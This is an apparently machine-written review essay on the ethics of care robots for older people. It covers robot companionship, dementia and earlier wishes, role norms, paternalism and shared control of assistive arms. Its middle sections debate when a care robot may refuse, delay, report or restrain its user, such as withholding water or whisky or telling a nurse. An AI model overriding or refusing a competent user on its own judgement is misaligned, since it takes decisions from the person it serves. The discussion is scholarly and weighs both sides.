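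On Tronto's account, a robot can take part in care without caring in this sense. A bed sensor can detect that someone is restless, an arm can bring a bottle, and software can ask whether that helped. A machine can't take responsibility the way a person can, so a person has to. If a robot detects a need at three in the morning and no person has to answer for what happens next, its sensors have added only attentiveness to the home.

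### The case against robot carers

*In the hands of machines?* (2006), by Robert Sparrow and Linda Sparrow, argues that using robots to provide emotional care and company is unethical.

1. Robots do not feel love or concern, and are unlikely ever to do so, because they don't share human frailty and mortality.
2. People who feel loved or looked after by a robot are therefore usually mistaken about what it is, perhaps without realising it.
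3. What most people want is real friends and real love, and a false belief that they have them does not satisfy this want.
4. The robot may therefore make such people happier, but it does not make them better off, and the deception harms them.
5. Anyone who gives robots this work intends the deception, and so treats older people as objects to manipulate.

The third premise relies on a thought experiment by Robert Nozick, in which a machine could give someone a convincing illusion of a much better life. Most people would refuse to live in that illusion, which suggests that they want more than pleasant experiences.

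The second premise is easier to doubt. A woman may know that her robot is a machine and enjoy talking to it anyway, much as people enjoy novels. The Sparrows accept that this can happen, but compare the benefit to having an interesting view from the window. The argument also depends on what people want, so it doesn't apply to someone who doesn't mind whether affection is genuine.

Sparrow's 2015 paper avoids that weakness by relying on an objective list. He imagines a nursing home without windows, where screens show famous gardens, beds turn their occupants, and a machine like a cross between an octopus and a car wash bathes them. The residents chat and laugh with robot companions. No outsider has set foot in the building for five years. Sparrow stipulates that the residents are happy, perhaps happier than they would be with overworked and sometimes rude human staff, and still calls the place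 a dystopia. He argues:

1. A life can contain happiness and satisfied desires and still go badly, because some goods matter whatever the person feels.
2. Any plausible list of these goods includes recognition and respect. Recognition consists of social relations that acknowledge someone as a particular individual and a valued member of a community. Respect consists of relations in which her aims count as much as other people's.
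3. Only relationships between human beings can provide recognition and respect. Machines have no inner life and do not share human vulnerability.
4. The residents have only machines to look after them, so they lack both goods and their lives go worse, even if they never notice.

As a rough guide, Sparrow says that courteous treatment by officials is a form of recognition, which an insult denies, while a vote is a form of respect, which an assault denies. He believes that even a person with severe dementia has a better life when others recognize and respect her, whether or not she is aware of it. This is the most contentious part of his view. A hedonist would reply that she is no worse off without recognition and respect if she feels the same either way.

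If the argument is sound, it shows that people need other people, but they could still have many robots as well. A dishwasher doesn't provide recognition either, and that is no reason not to have one. The imaginary home is bad because nobody comes, so the objection to care robots depends largely on whether they would replace people.

### Will robots replace people?

Sparrow thinks robots will replace human carers. Care providers are under pressure to cut costs, and the Sparrows reported that staff accounted for 75 to 80% of operating costs in Australian homes for people with high care needs. Sparrow also points out that if robots don't replace human carers, they can't solve the shortage that people cite as the reason for building them. Replacing even a cleaner matters, since a cleaner may be one of the few people a frail person talks to all week. They might also argue with the cleaner about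 where the armchair should go, and the Sparrows think getting one's way is valuable partly because another person has taken one's wishes seriously.

The evidence is mixed. Visits to residents' rooms reportedly halved at the Japanese facility that installed the eLive bed monitor, which is the kind of change Sparrow fears. But in the Japanese home that James Wright studied, robots made more work for the staff. For the Marquises, the alternative to Robbie is often an unfilled shift. The Sparrows would say a fair comparison also includes better pay for carers, which might fill that shift.

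Someone who rejects objective lists still has reason to worry about lost contact. The Sharkeys cite a study by Wilson and colleagues that followed 823 older people in Chicago for up to five years and found that lonelier people were more likely to develop Alzheimer's disease. This doesn't prove loneliness causes the disease, because its early stages may make people withdraw. Still, many other studies link social contact to better health and less stress.

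### What robots might do better

The Sharkeys share many of these concerns but think that robots could improve older people's lives. They give the example of a robotic wheelchair that would come when called and take its user to the toilet. With one, the man in the hospital would not have had to beg for a bottle. A powered suit might help a frail person get to places where she can meet people. The Sharkeys think it matters a good deal who controls the machine. People could feel like objects if staff use a robot to move them about, whereas a robot they command themselves could give them back some control.

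They also suggest that some people might prefer a robot for intimate tasks such as bathing and toileting. Sparrow agrees, because people are often embarrassed to have someone else do these things. But the robot has to work well. In *Reconceptualizing Autonomy in Elderly Care in the Robot Era* (Li, 2022), a carer at a nursing home in Suzhou, China, describes a toileting robot that required people to lie still in one position and rubbed against their skin. The staff ended up doing the job themselves. This is one carer's account of one product, but it shows that replacing a person with a robot doesn't automatically restore dignity.

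Sparrow gives three reasons why an older person's choice of a robot doesn't settle whether it serves her wellbeing. First, other people show her respect by honouring her choice, but she still gets no recognition from the robot. Second, her options may be limited. If a government spends money on robots instead of wages, she may have to choose between a robot and no help, so accepting the robot is little evidence of what she would have liked. Deusdad (2024), in *Ethical implications in using robots among older adults living with dementia*, adds that if robots become cheap, richer people will be able to choose between human and robot care while poorer people will not. Third, the robot's designers gain power over her because they decide which activities and goals it supports. Sparrow expects engineers, officials and companies to give too little weight to the aims of isolated older people, which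 would be a failure of respect even if she had chosen the robot freely.

Poor human care is the biggest problem for Sparrow's argument. The man in the hospital was surrounded by people who showed him little recognition or respect. Sparrow replies that people widely see such treatment as a moral failing, whereas nobody can blame a robot for lacking respect. That is true, but blaming the staff doesn't give a patient the help he needs. The most convincing position seems to be that robots are a good way to help patients who are ignored when they need the toilet, but that having them doesn't justify leaving a ward so short of staff that nobody has time to talk.

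### Margo

It can be unclear what a person's wellbeing consists of, and dementia can also make it unclear whose wellbeing is at stake. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a woman in her fifties with Alzheimer's disease. Andrew Firlik, a medical student, had visited her and written about her. She read mysteries but skipped from page to page at random, painted much the same picture every day, and loved peanut butter and jelly sandwiches. Firlik thought she was one of the happiest people he had known.

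Dworkin then imagines that years earlier, while still mentally competent, Margo had signed a document saying that if she developed Alzheimer's disease, she should receive no treatment for any other life-threatening illness. If she now catches pneumonia, which antibiotics would easily cure, should her doctors obey the document?

Dworkin distinguishes experiential interests, which are in enjoying oneself and not suffering, from critical interests. Critical interests concern what a person believes makes her life as a whole a good one, such as raising her children well or not ending her days in a state she would have found degrading. He argues that Margo can no longer form views about her life as a whole, so her earlier views still stand, and respecting her autonomy means following the document. He allows that people might have other reasons, such as compassion, for treating her.

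The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 that the woman the doctors would leave to die is the one who enjoys her sandwiches. Healthy people who write such documents often know little about life with dementia, and they can't revise their instructions after learning what it is like. Dresser also doubts that most people care as much as Dworkin does about giving their lives a coherent shape, since many take life as it comes. She thinks doctors should give priority to the interests Margo has now.

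A care robot would seldom face Dworkin's question, but it could raise smaller versions of it every day. Suppose Margo had written that she never wanted a machine to pretend to be fond of her, but now spends her afternoons stroking a robot seal and laughing. Dworkin's argument implies that taking the seal away would honour her critical interests, while Dresser's implies that it would take a pleasure from someone who can't understand why the seal is gone.

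Dresser's argument is stronger here, particularly because the loss to the present Margo is certain and the earlier Margo may have been imagining something quite different.

Margo's earlier wishes should count for more when she doesn't mind either way now. If she laughs just as much with a cat or a visitor as with the robot, her family can offer those instead and respect what she wrote.

The way engineers build a robot may decide such cases before anyone has discussed them. A robot that learns what Margo wants only from what she does today would act in line with Dresser's view, while one that keeps to the preferences she had at the start would act in line with Dworkin's.

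Both philosophers may also draw too sharp a line between the two Margos. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska argued in 1999 that many people with dementia still value things, and don't merely enjoy them, even after they can no longer grasp their lives as a whole. Deusdad reviews similar work in dementia studies. Tom Kitwood and Kathleen Bredin, for example, thought that the main psychological task of dementia care was to sustain a person's personhood, which depends on other people as well as on the person's own memory. On that view, a robot seal might serve Margo best by helping her take part in social life. It would do more for her by getting her to talk to the woman in the next chair than by keeping her quiet.

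### Following the norms of a role

If nobody can define wellbeing exactly, designers might do better to aim at something else. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI systems follow standards suited to their social role, and that everyone with a stake in the system negotiate those standards.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences aren't basic. People prefer things for reasons, and because of what they value, so a robot that looks only at preferences misses why they matter. Preferences can also be incomplete. A man choosing between moving in with his daughter and staying in his own home may not prefer either, but a robot that scores both options would still steer him towards one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to running someone's whole life by such scores, but they accept that a score can work for a narrow task, such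 as choosing between tea and cocoa. It can also work for buying groceries, because people can usually say how they weigh cost against quality.

For a general-purpose assistant, they suggest starting from the ideal of a good assistant, which does not presume to know what the person wants. When options are hard to compare, it helps her make an informed choice without pretending to know which is best. It gives weight to her values, which may take priority over a momentary request, and it lets those values change without manipulating her. It also respects other people and may refuse to help her harm them.

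This is closer to existing practice than it sounds. When companies train language models on human feedback, they often ask people to judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless and truthful. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that these people are applying a standard, not reporting what they would like for themselves. The assistant still has to learn each user's preferences, but that is separate from learning how to help someone given those preferences. A robot could therefore use an assistance game within its role. It might use one to work out whether the woman wants tea, while the norms of its role forbid it to read her letters to find out.

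The role of carer gives a plausible answer about the trifle. A good carer would know about the woman's diabetes and check whether her blood sugar was low. If it wasn't, he might mention the two helpings she had already eaten and offer berries. He would not lecture her in front of her guests. If she asked for trifle every night, he would talk to her about it at a quieter time. He could do all this without a theory of wellbeing, and the woman would know roughly what to expect from him.

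The role gives less guidance when people disagree about what it involves. The ACCOMPANY focus groups, for example, could not agree on whether a carer should do only what the person wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't claim to settle such disputes, but they expect people to agree more easily on a limited set of norms than on how to compare everyone's preferences. That seems right for matters such as privacy and emergencies, but less clearly so for the trifle, where people disagree about the norm itself.

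Norms for human carers may also fit a machine badly. Earp and colleagues note that an AI system doesn't tire, can't be hurt, and probably can't take moral responsibility. A robot needs a rule against reminding someone to walk forty times a day, which human carers don't need because they would give up first. Roles also change over time. Doctors once expected patients to do as they were told, and many now try to make decisions with them. A robot trained on how carers behaved in the past could preserve habits the profession has since abandoned, and it could also learn from the nurse who would have changed the sheets.

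It therefore matters who takes part in the negotiation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that designers could give more weight to the judgements of the people a system is most likely to harm. The Sparrows proposed something similar for care robots in 2006. A representative group of older people would question roboticists, other experts on care and critics at length, and then vote. They would compare robots with real alternatives, such as shorter visits from human carers, as well as with having no carer. The Sparrows expected such a group to reject most of the uses roboticists had suggested.

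People with advanced dementia could hardly take part in a vote like that. Deusdad describes research in which a helper enables people with cognitive problems to join in designing technology, and this approach could include some of them. For someone like Margo, other people would still have to decide what a good carer does, and judge mainly from her responses whether they were right.

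## May a care robot refuse or override its user?

A user may ask for something that is bad for her. The ACCOMPANY focus groups discussed the mild case of Marie, who is 78 and lives alone. She has leg ulcers, which heal better if she moves about, and a nurse changes the dressings once a week. Several times a day her robot suggests that they walk to the window together. But Marie is afraid of falling and finds walking uncomfortable, so she stays in her chair and sends the robot to the kitchen for water. The nurse would like her to walk there with the robot and let it carry the drink back. When the nurse asks, Marie always claims to be moving around more.

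### What older people and carers thought

*Can a service robot which supports independent living of older people disobey a command?* (Bedaf, Draper and colleagues, 2016) reports the views of older people, informal carers and professional carers. Most of the older participants thought the user should always stay in control, even if other people thought the user was deciding badly. Informal and professional carers broadly agreed, but both groups made an exception for people with cognitive impairments. Some professional carers also wanted the robot to go against a competent user's wishes when the user's safety was at stake.

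Few participants objected to reminders, but participants disliked the idea of frequent ones. One didn't want a robot standing by the chair every half hour during a thrilling film. Another pointed out that the robot wouldn't detect whether Marie was having a bad day or had a hangover. But a participant who had spent four months in a chair wanted the robot to be more forthright, because it takes a lot of persuasion to get up when you know it will hurt.

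People worried that Marie could come to harm if the robot refused to fetch her water. An older participant thought she would go without and become dehydrated, and an informal carer said she might be unable to get up. The professionals agreed that a robot must never harm its user, so it would have to give in eventually, and Marie could just wait for that if she knew it would happen.

Bedaf and colleagues found some of these views inconsistent. Older participants wanted the user to always be in control, but also thought that someone who had agreed to have the robot should keep to the agreement even when it nagged her. One compared ignoring the robot to seeing a doctor and then not taking the medicine. Professionals wanted users to run their own lives, but could imagine a robot that refused them. The older participants' views are easier to reconcile than the professionals', since making an agreement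 is also a way of exercising control.

Bedaf and colleagues are uneasy about the general preference for obedience. They describe a "care gap" between what a person can still do for herself and what she must be able to do to live at home. A robot that fetches Marie's water fills part of this gap. But if she loses the ability to walk because she no longer needs to, the gap widens, perhaps beyond what the robot can fill. Some professionals had seen clients adopt a "why should I?" attitude when a carer was there to do things for them. According to the study's list of topics, both kinds of carer talked about independence, but none of the older people's groups did. The warning that the gap could widen is a prediction, since the study recorded discussions and didn't measure anyone's walking.

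### Why autonomy might come first

In *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, Sorell and Draper (2014) propose six values for the design of a companion robot: autonomy, independence, enablement (having the means to carry out one's choices), safety, privacy and social connectedness. When these values conflict, they think autonomy should normally take priority.

One argument against overriding older users compares them with younger adults. A forgetful man of 45 still runs his own life, and so does a woman of 30 who can't walk after an accident. Forgetfulness and frailty are therefore not good reasons to take decisions away from a woman of 80. Unless her mind is impaired, she has the same right as they do to make mistakes and take the consequences.

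Sorell and Draper accept that this right has limits. Amanda and Noel Sharkey had asked what a lifting robot should do if its user told it to drop her over the side of a high balcony. Sorell and Draper think the robot should refuse even if she is competent and has made up her mind, because it normally couldn't tell that she was competent.

They reply that most risks are much smaller, so this need not mean that safety ranks above autonomy. Someone may prefer a week of bruises to sitting still or using a walking frame. A fall that is minor at 45 may be serious at 90, so the threshold for interfering can't be the same at every age. But it has to be quite high, or the robot will override most of an older person's decisions for the sake of safety. Users should therefore be able to switch off prompts to use a walking frame, for example.

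Their view of a case like Marie's is less definite than the ranking suggests. They argue that the robot would not necessarily violate her autonomy by refusing to do what she could reasonably do for herself, if she had agreed to this when it arrived. That is plausible as long as she can cancel the arrangement. People ask friends to hide their cigarettes, but a friend who refused to give them back a year later would be going too far. Even if she can cancel, the provider may respond by taking the robot away, and she would then lose everything else it did for her.

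The focus groups supported most of this ranking, but gave safety comparable weight where serious harm was possible. For example, they insisted on an alarm for Louis's falls. In 2014, Draper and Sorell had suggested that competent people might be allowed to decide what counts as an emergency. The groups would not let Louis decide this, and in 2017 Draper and Sorell concluded that safety might matter more than they had supposed.

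The groups may have been right about Louis, but their agreement doesn't prove it. Draper and Sorell thought some of the participants' concerns were highly paternalistic and might reflect general attitudes to older people. To test this, one could ask the same participants about a 45-year-old man with epilepsy who falls just as often and also wants no alarm. If they would leave the decision to him, their view of Louis probably depends more on his age than on the danger.

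### The case for limited paternalism

Paternalism is interference with a person's choice for that person's own good. The philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished soft paternalism from hard. A soft paternalist interferes only when a choice is not really the person's own, for example because she is misinformed, under pressure or confused. In the standard example, from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), a man is about to cross a bridge that he doesn't know is unsafe. A passer-by may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. Once he understands the danger, a soft paternalist lets him cross if he still wants to, but a hard paternalist may keep holding him back.

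If Marie wrongly believes that rest will heal her ulcers, a soft paternalist would have the robot correct her. But if she knows that walking would help and still prefers to sit with her cat, only a hard paternalist would have the robot try to make her walk by refusing to fetch her water.

The best argument for going this far is that it could protect her later choices. If Marie becomes unable to walk, she may have to leave her home, and she would then have much less control over her life than if someone had pushed her to get up in time. Sorell and Draper note that physiotherapists often coax patients through uncomfortable exercises, and sometimes coerce them. Some patients are presumably grateful afterwards.

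This is a good reason for encouraging Marie to walk, but a weaker one for withholding her water. Interference can be justified by its results only if it works, and the focus groups provide no evidence that this kind would. Professional carers expected that if a robot switched off the television at six to make someone exercise, she would only resent exercise more.

### Does it matter that a machine is doing it?

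In *Navigating autonomy, privacy, and ageism in robot home care with aged users*, Liedo (2024) argues that robots for competent older adults should never act paternalistically, even where a person might. Her example is ROB-IN, a Spanish project to develop a home robot that fetches things, encourages exercise and passes health information to carers.

Liedo thinks it would be wrong for a care robot to take salt off the table because its user should avoid it, though people could reasonably disagree about whether the user's daughter would be right to do the same. Liedo relies on Tsung-Hsing Ho's argument that paternalism is permissible only within certain relationships. A parent may forbid a child to eat too many sweets, but a stranger has much less right to. A robot can't have the necessary relationship with anyone. Liedo adds that older people already face prejudice about their competence,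 and that a robot doesn't need to settle such conflicts because its user will normally have relatives and health workers who can.

Ho's argument is convincing about salt but less convincing about emergencies. In Mill's example, a stranger may pull a man back from an unsafe bridge without knowing him, and it is hard to see why a robot may not do the same. The argument therefore seems to rule out hard paternalism by robots, but not all soft paternalism.

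Liedo concludes that robots should not act paternalistically without human supervision, but may take part in paternalism by people if that paternalism is itself justified. Much depends on what counts as supervision. A nurse who knows the user, has talked to her about salt and reviews the decision is supervising the robot, but a company that ships every robot with a low-salt setting is not, even though a person chose the setting.

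### From reminding to restraining

A robot has several options between silent obedience and force, both with Marie and with Emma, the alcoholic patient in the Robohub poll who can't fetch her own drinks.

| Response | Marie asks for water | Emma asks for whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Remind | Mentions the nurse's advice and fetches the water | Mentions the doctor's advice and pours the whisky |
| Persuade | Asks what puts her off walking and offers to come along | Asks what is wrong tonight and suggests a smaller glass or a call to a friend |
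| Delay | Offers to fetch it in ten minutes if she still doesn't want to walk | Asks her to wait and explains why |
| Refuse | Leaves the water in the kitchen | Leaves the bottle in the cupboard |
| Report | Tells the nurse that she isn't walking | Tells her doctor or her family |
| Restrain or force | Pulls her out of the chair | Takes the glass out of her hand |

Responses further down the table generally require a more serious danger or better evidence that the choice is not the user's own. The order is only rough, because Emma may mind being reported more than being refused, even though reporting leaves her free to drink. The severity of a refusal also depends on the user's alternatives. Marie can get to the kitchen herself, though it hurts, but Emma can't get the whisky without the robot. A lifting robot that refuses to put a person down is also restraining her, because she can't leave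 its arms.

For Marie, persuasion seems the best response, provided that it addresses her reasons. Draper and Sorell object to "let's do it together" coaxing when it treats an adult's reluctance as childish stubbornness. Offering someone an arm addresses a fear of tripping, but offering to get wet with them doesn't address a dislike of walking in the rain. Marie is afraid of falling, so company might help if the robot can steady her. The robot should not refuse to fetch her water unless she has asked it to be strict and can still change her mind. If she declines to walk, it should fetch the water and let her decide what to tell the nurse.

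Sorell and Draper place requests for too much food, drink or tobacco between refusing exercise and asking to be dropped from a balcony. They compare these requests to conflicts in public health between what people want and what is good for them, but leave them unresolved. If Emma understands the risk, she has the same right as other adults to drink against her doctor's advice. Her addiction makes it less clear that she is choosing freely, but it also makes suddenly refusing her alcohol dangerous, because heavy drinkers who stop abruptly can have seizures. Emma and her doctor should therefore plan any reduction together, and the robot could then follow the plan.

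A delay is easier to justify. If Emma took a strong sedative half an hour ago and may have forgotten, the combination could be dangerous, and the robot can tell her this before it does anything else. Sorell and Draper give a similar example in which a robot detects a flood, cuts off the water to prevent immediate damage, and asks the user to decide what to do next.

Some refusals protect other people, so they are not paternalistic. *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023* (2023) considers a care-home robot that fetches items such as medicines, wallets and medical records for residents, staff and visitors. If it refuses to bring a visitor someone else's wallet, it is protecting the owner. The paper recommends that a robot that disobeys explain why and, where possible, suggest an alternative. Marie and Emma would benefit from this too. Without an explanation, a user may think the robot has broken down,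 and she can't challenge its reason for refusing.

### Learning priorities from ethicists

The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson want robots to choose among such responses by rules that a program infers from cases. Their paper *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents* starts from prima facie duties, which bind unless a weightier duty overrides them. Their program, GenEth, develops a rule through a dialogue with ethicists. Each case consists of two possible actions, scores for how far each action satisfies or violates each duty, and a judgement about which action is better. GenEth subtracts one action's scores from the other's and looks for a general rule that fits all the judgements.

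For example, a patient refuses a medicine that he needs to avoid harm. Telling an overseer, such as a nurse, scores +1 for preventing harm and −1 for respecting autonomy, while keeping quiet scores −1 and +1. Telling is therefore 2 points better on harm and 2 points worse on autonomy, and the judgement is that the robot should tell. From cases like this, the program inferred that a robot should tell the overseer if at least one of these conditions holds:

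- telling is at least 1 point better at preventing harm;
- telling is at least 3 points better at providing a benefit;
- telling is no more than 1 point worse on harm, 3 points worse on benefit and 1 point worse on autonomy.

If the medicine would only make the patient a little more comfortable, telling might score +1 for benefit and −1 for autonomy, while keeping quiet might score −1 for benefit and +1 for autonomy. Telling is then 2 points better on benefit and 2 points worse on autonomy. None of the conditions for telling is met, so the robot keeps quiet.

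The first condition leaves out autonomy, so preventing any harm on the scale justifies telling, however much the patient objects. This nearly reverses Sorell and Draper's ranking. The harm scores run only from −1 to +1, so a bruise and a death score the same. The outcome can also depend on how a case is described. Applied to Marie's walking, the same rule would have the robot report her if someone had classed slow healing as a harm, but not if they had classed faster healing as a small benefit.

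Anderson and Anderson illustrate the method with an imaginary robot called ETHEL in an assisted living facility. ETHEL reminds a resident to take his medicine, but he is busy talking and puts it off, which the robot accepts. Later it reminds him again, because a doctor has said he will soon be in pain without it. ETHEL never forces him to do anything, but when he ignores the second reminder, it explains the problem, and when he still doesn't respond, it tells a nurse.

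The Andersons put a prototype on a small humanoid robot called Nao. Their later paper with Vincent Berenz, *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (2018), applied the method to both a simulated and a physical robot.

Five ethicists also answered 28 questions from four domains, and 123 of their 140 answers (about 88%) matched the program's. But one of the five had worked on the project, and about 60% of the questions came from cases the program had learned from, so this is weak evidence that the program handles new cases well.

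*A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot* raises a common objection to programming morality into machines: neither the public nor philosophers agree on moral principles. The Andersons reply that ethicists often agree about particular cases, and that it would be unwise to use such machines where they can't agree. That restriction is sensible, but it doesn't explain why ethicists should be the judges. Many older people in the focus groups would have put autonomy first, and the program could learn from their judgements just as easily.

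### When the user can't make the decision

ACCOMPANY and ROB-IN are both meant for people who can decide for themselves. Liedo thinks someone who loses this ability is no longer a suitable user. That avoids a hard problem for the designers, but the person may lose her robot just when she needs more help. Some robots already help people with dementia, as Robbie helps Brian Marquis.

Decision-making capacity is the ability to make a particular decision. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that adults have it. A person lacks capacity for a decision if an impairment of her mind or brain leaves her unable to understand the relevant information, retain it long enough to decide, use or weigh it, or communicate her choice by any means. Before treating her as unable to decide, others must take all practicable steps to help her do so. Neither an unwise choice nor a diagnosis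 by itself shows that she lacks capacity. A woman with dementia may be able to choose between water and tea but not to decide whether to stop her antibiotics.

If she can't make a decision, the people who make it for her must act in her best interests. As well as her health, they must consider her past and present wishes, her feelings, beliefs and values. They must involve her as far as they can, consult those who care for her where practicable, and consider whether a less restrictive option would do. The Act permits restraint only if the person using it reasonably believes that it is necessary to prevent harm to her, and only in proportion to that harm. Restraint includes restricting her movement even if she doesn't resist, so using a robot to block her door would presumably count.

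Article 12 of the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006), which the UK ratified in 2009, recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and requires safeguards that respect their rights, will and preferences. In 2014 the committee that monitors the convention interpreted this to mean that states should stop letting others decide for disabled people in their supposed best interests, and instead support them in making their own decisions. The committee said that if serious efforts fail to establish what a person wants, others should follow the best interpretation of her will and preferences. Several governments and many legal scholars dispute the committee's reading.

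Suppose Marie develops dementia and can no longer understand why she should walk. Under the English Act, her carers could conclude, after considering her wishes, that getting her up despite her protests was in her best interests. On the committee's reading, they would have to work out what her refusal meant. If she was afraid of falling, a rail might help, but if she just wanted to stay with the cat, they should leave her there.

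The convention's standard is harder to apply when a person's will and preferences conflict. A man who gave up alcohol thirty years ago, and was proud of it, may ask for whisky every evening once he has dementia. This is much like the conflict between Margo's earlier wishes and her present pleasures, and the convention doesn't specify which should prevail.

### Could a robot assess capacity?

Parts of the English test look easy to automate. A robot could explain why the nurse wants Marie to walk, ask her to repeat it in her own words, and ask again ten minutes later. Judging whether she can weigh the information is much harder. She may disregard the risk to her leg because she can't grasp it, or because she cares more about the cat. A robot might also fail to understand her speech after a stroke and wrongly record that she can't communicate.

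The worst error would be to infer that a user lacks capacity because she disagrees. A robot that took Marie's refusals as evidence of confusion would judge her more confused each time she refused, and so have more reason to ignore her. The rule about unwise choices exists partly to prevent this reasoning.

A robot that helps someone with dementia has to assume something about her ability to choose whenever it follows or ignores a request. Human carers make such judgements all day without a formal assessment. The robot can assume she is able to choose when she asks for tea or the radio, because a mistake would do little harm. If she asks for a second dose of a powerful medicine, it should wait and call a person.

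A robot may be better suited to noticing that something has changed. If a woman who orders tea every morning suddenly doesn't know what a kettle is, she may have delirium from an infection, which a doctor can treat but a nurse who visits once a week might miss. An alert from the robot could help her regain her capacity. But a relative who wants control of her money could use the robot's record as evidence that she can't make her own decisions. A trained person should therefore talk to her about the decision in question rather than rely on a record of her worst mornings.

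## How much control do users want to keep?

A user who is entitled to decide may still not want to make every decision herself. Someone who can't move her arms and wants a drink could steer a robot arm to the cup, tell the arm which cup she wants and let it fetch it, or leave the robot to work out that she is thirsty. Each increase in automation saves her effort, but users don't always prefer the more automated robot.

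### From joystick to full automation

At one end of the range, the user commands every movement. A robot arm may have seven joints, but the joysticks that wheelchair users know control only two or three directions at once, so the user has to switch modes, for example from moving the gripper to turning it. In *Point and Go* (2025), Wang, Jiang and colleagues timed 11 non-disabled volunteers who used this standard method to move a banana, pour cereal and open a cabinet. On average, a task took 112 seconds and 11 mode switches. With a better arrangement of the controls, it took 77 seconds and 7 switches.

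A severe impairment makes steering a robot arm far slower. In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (2020), Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues mention a man who had tried to feed himself with an arm with no automatic functions. He said it took him about 45 minutes to pick up one piece of fruit and bring it to his mouth.

With more automation, the user chooses the goal and the robot plans the movement. At the highest level of automation, the robot also decides what to do and when. Shared control lies in between, because the user's commands and the robot's plan together determine the movement.

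### Reaching for the wrong cup

The usual rule for shared control is a weighted average:

u = (1 − a) × user command + a × robot command

Here u is the velocity the arm follows, and a is a number between 0 and 1. The joystick controls the arm at a = 0 and has no effect at a = 1.

Suppose the woman with a tremor is steering an arm towards her tea. The gripper is halfway between two cups, 30 cm from each. Hers is on the left, and she pushes the joystick left, which commands 10 cm a second. The robot has guessed that she wants the cup on the right, and commands 10 cm a second that way. If movement to the left counts as positive:

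- at a = 0.2, u = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = 6, so the gripper reaches her cup in 5 seconds instead of 3;
- at a = 0.8, u = 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−10) = −6, so the gripper travels to the wrong cup while she pushes the other way.

At a = 0.8, she would have to command 40 cm a second just to hold the arm still, which her joystick may not allow. If she lets go to rest her hand, her command is zero and the arm moves toward the wrong cup at 8 cm a second, as if she had agreed to it, unless the designers make the arm stop whenever she lets go.

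A high value of a also reduces the effect of her tremor on the arm. If the tremor adds 5 cm a second of shaking to her commands, the arm shakes at 4 cm a second when a is 0.2 and at 1 cm a second when a is 0.8. When the guess is right, the higher setting spills less tea. But the rule also shrinks any command she gives to object, by the same fraction as her tremor.

Engineers can let a vary, and often raise it as the robot becomes more certain of the goal. Her push to the left is evidence about which cup she wants, so a robot that keeps updating its guess may soon correct it. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), Fu, Xu and colleagues keep a at 0 until the robot gives some goal a probability above 0.8. They then raise it only to 0.1, so that the user can always override the robot. With a at 0.1, the gripper in the example would still move towards her cup at 8 cm a second. If her commands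 point away from every goal the robot has proposed, it stops helping, and only she can open or close the gripper.

### Two earlier experiments with disabled users

*On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction* (Kim, Hazlett and colleagues, 2010) reports a trial in Florida with ten people who had injured their spinal cords an average of 17 years earlier. (A 2012 journal article by Kim, Knudsen and colleagues, *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction*, appears to describe the same trial.) Most participants could not grasp any of the test objects unaided. Kim and colleagues randomly assigned them to two groups, which practised with the same robot arm once a week for three weeks. One group controlled the gripper's position and angle manually. The other clicked on an object in a camera picture, and the arm moved to it and grasped it. Both groups had to fetch six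 everyday objects from a shelf at worktop height and another near the floor.

The automatic group worked faster and needed fewer clicks, though *Cyber Human Interaction* (2022), which discusses the research, reports a difference in effort but no significant difference in time. The automatic group averaged 2.00 and the manual group 2.19 on a scale from −3 to +3 for a device's effect on a person's life, although Kim and colleagues had expected the automatic group to be more satisfied as well.

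This result is weaker than it may sound. The gap is small, Kim and colleagues report no significance test for it, and no participant could compare the two methods because each used only one. The automatic group also scored slightly higher on self-esteem. The trial shows that greatly reducing users' effort need not make them happier with a robot, but it doesn't show that people prefer manual control.

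Kim and colleagues also found that satisfaction fell steeply as the number of clicks rose in the automatic group (correlation −0.9) but hardly fell in the manual group (−0.3). They infer that people tolerate their own poor performance better than a machine's. A study of ten people can't establish this, but it is plausible.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied a robot that feeds people with a fork. The "autonomy" in their title refers to the robot's degree of automation. Ten people with mobility impairments, aged 28 to 57, ate pieces of apple, strawberry and melon in the laboratory. In the least automated version, the user chose how the fork should pierce the fruit, how it should approach the mouth, and when. In other versions the robot made one of these three decisions, and was sometimes programmed to make a mistake. The robot carried out the movements itself in every version, so even in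 the least automated one users did not steer the fork as they would with a joystick. Eight more people with impairments judged the versions from videos.

Most participants would still have used the least automated version, though they found it more work than a fully automatic one they had tried earlier. They had no clear preference for the versions in which the robot made one of the decisions, and the differences between versions were not statistically significant. One reason may be that automating a single decision did not noticeably reduce their effort. On average, they said they would accept the robot failing to pick up food about 30% of the time and making mistakes near the mouth about 25% of the time.

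### Newer robots and who tests them

Feeding robots have since been tested outside the laboratory. Five people with motor impairments and a community researcher used one to eat meals of their choice in a cafeteria, an office or a conference room. In a second study, a community researcher used it to feed himself ten meals at home over five days. The robot sometimes failed in unexpected ways, and users worked around these failures by changing how much it did by itself. *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019) reports that Henry Evans, a quadriplegic pioneer of assistive robotics, also used a mobile robot to feed himself at home.

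Several shared-control systems of 2026 use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a plain-language instruction into movements. These models still often fail at delicate work. In *SAPS* (June 2026), Zhou, Yang and colleagues blended such a model's movements with commands from 14 participants. The best version of the system succeeded in 77% of trials on a real robot, against 35% for people steering alone and 8% for the model alone. Participants had to intervene only 45% of the time.

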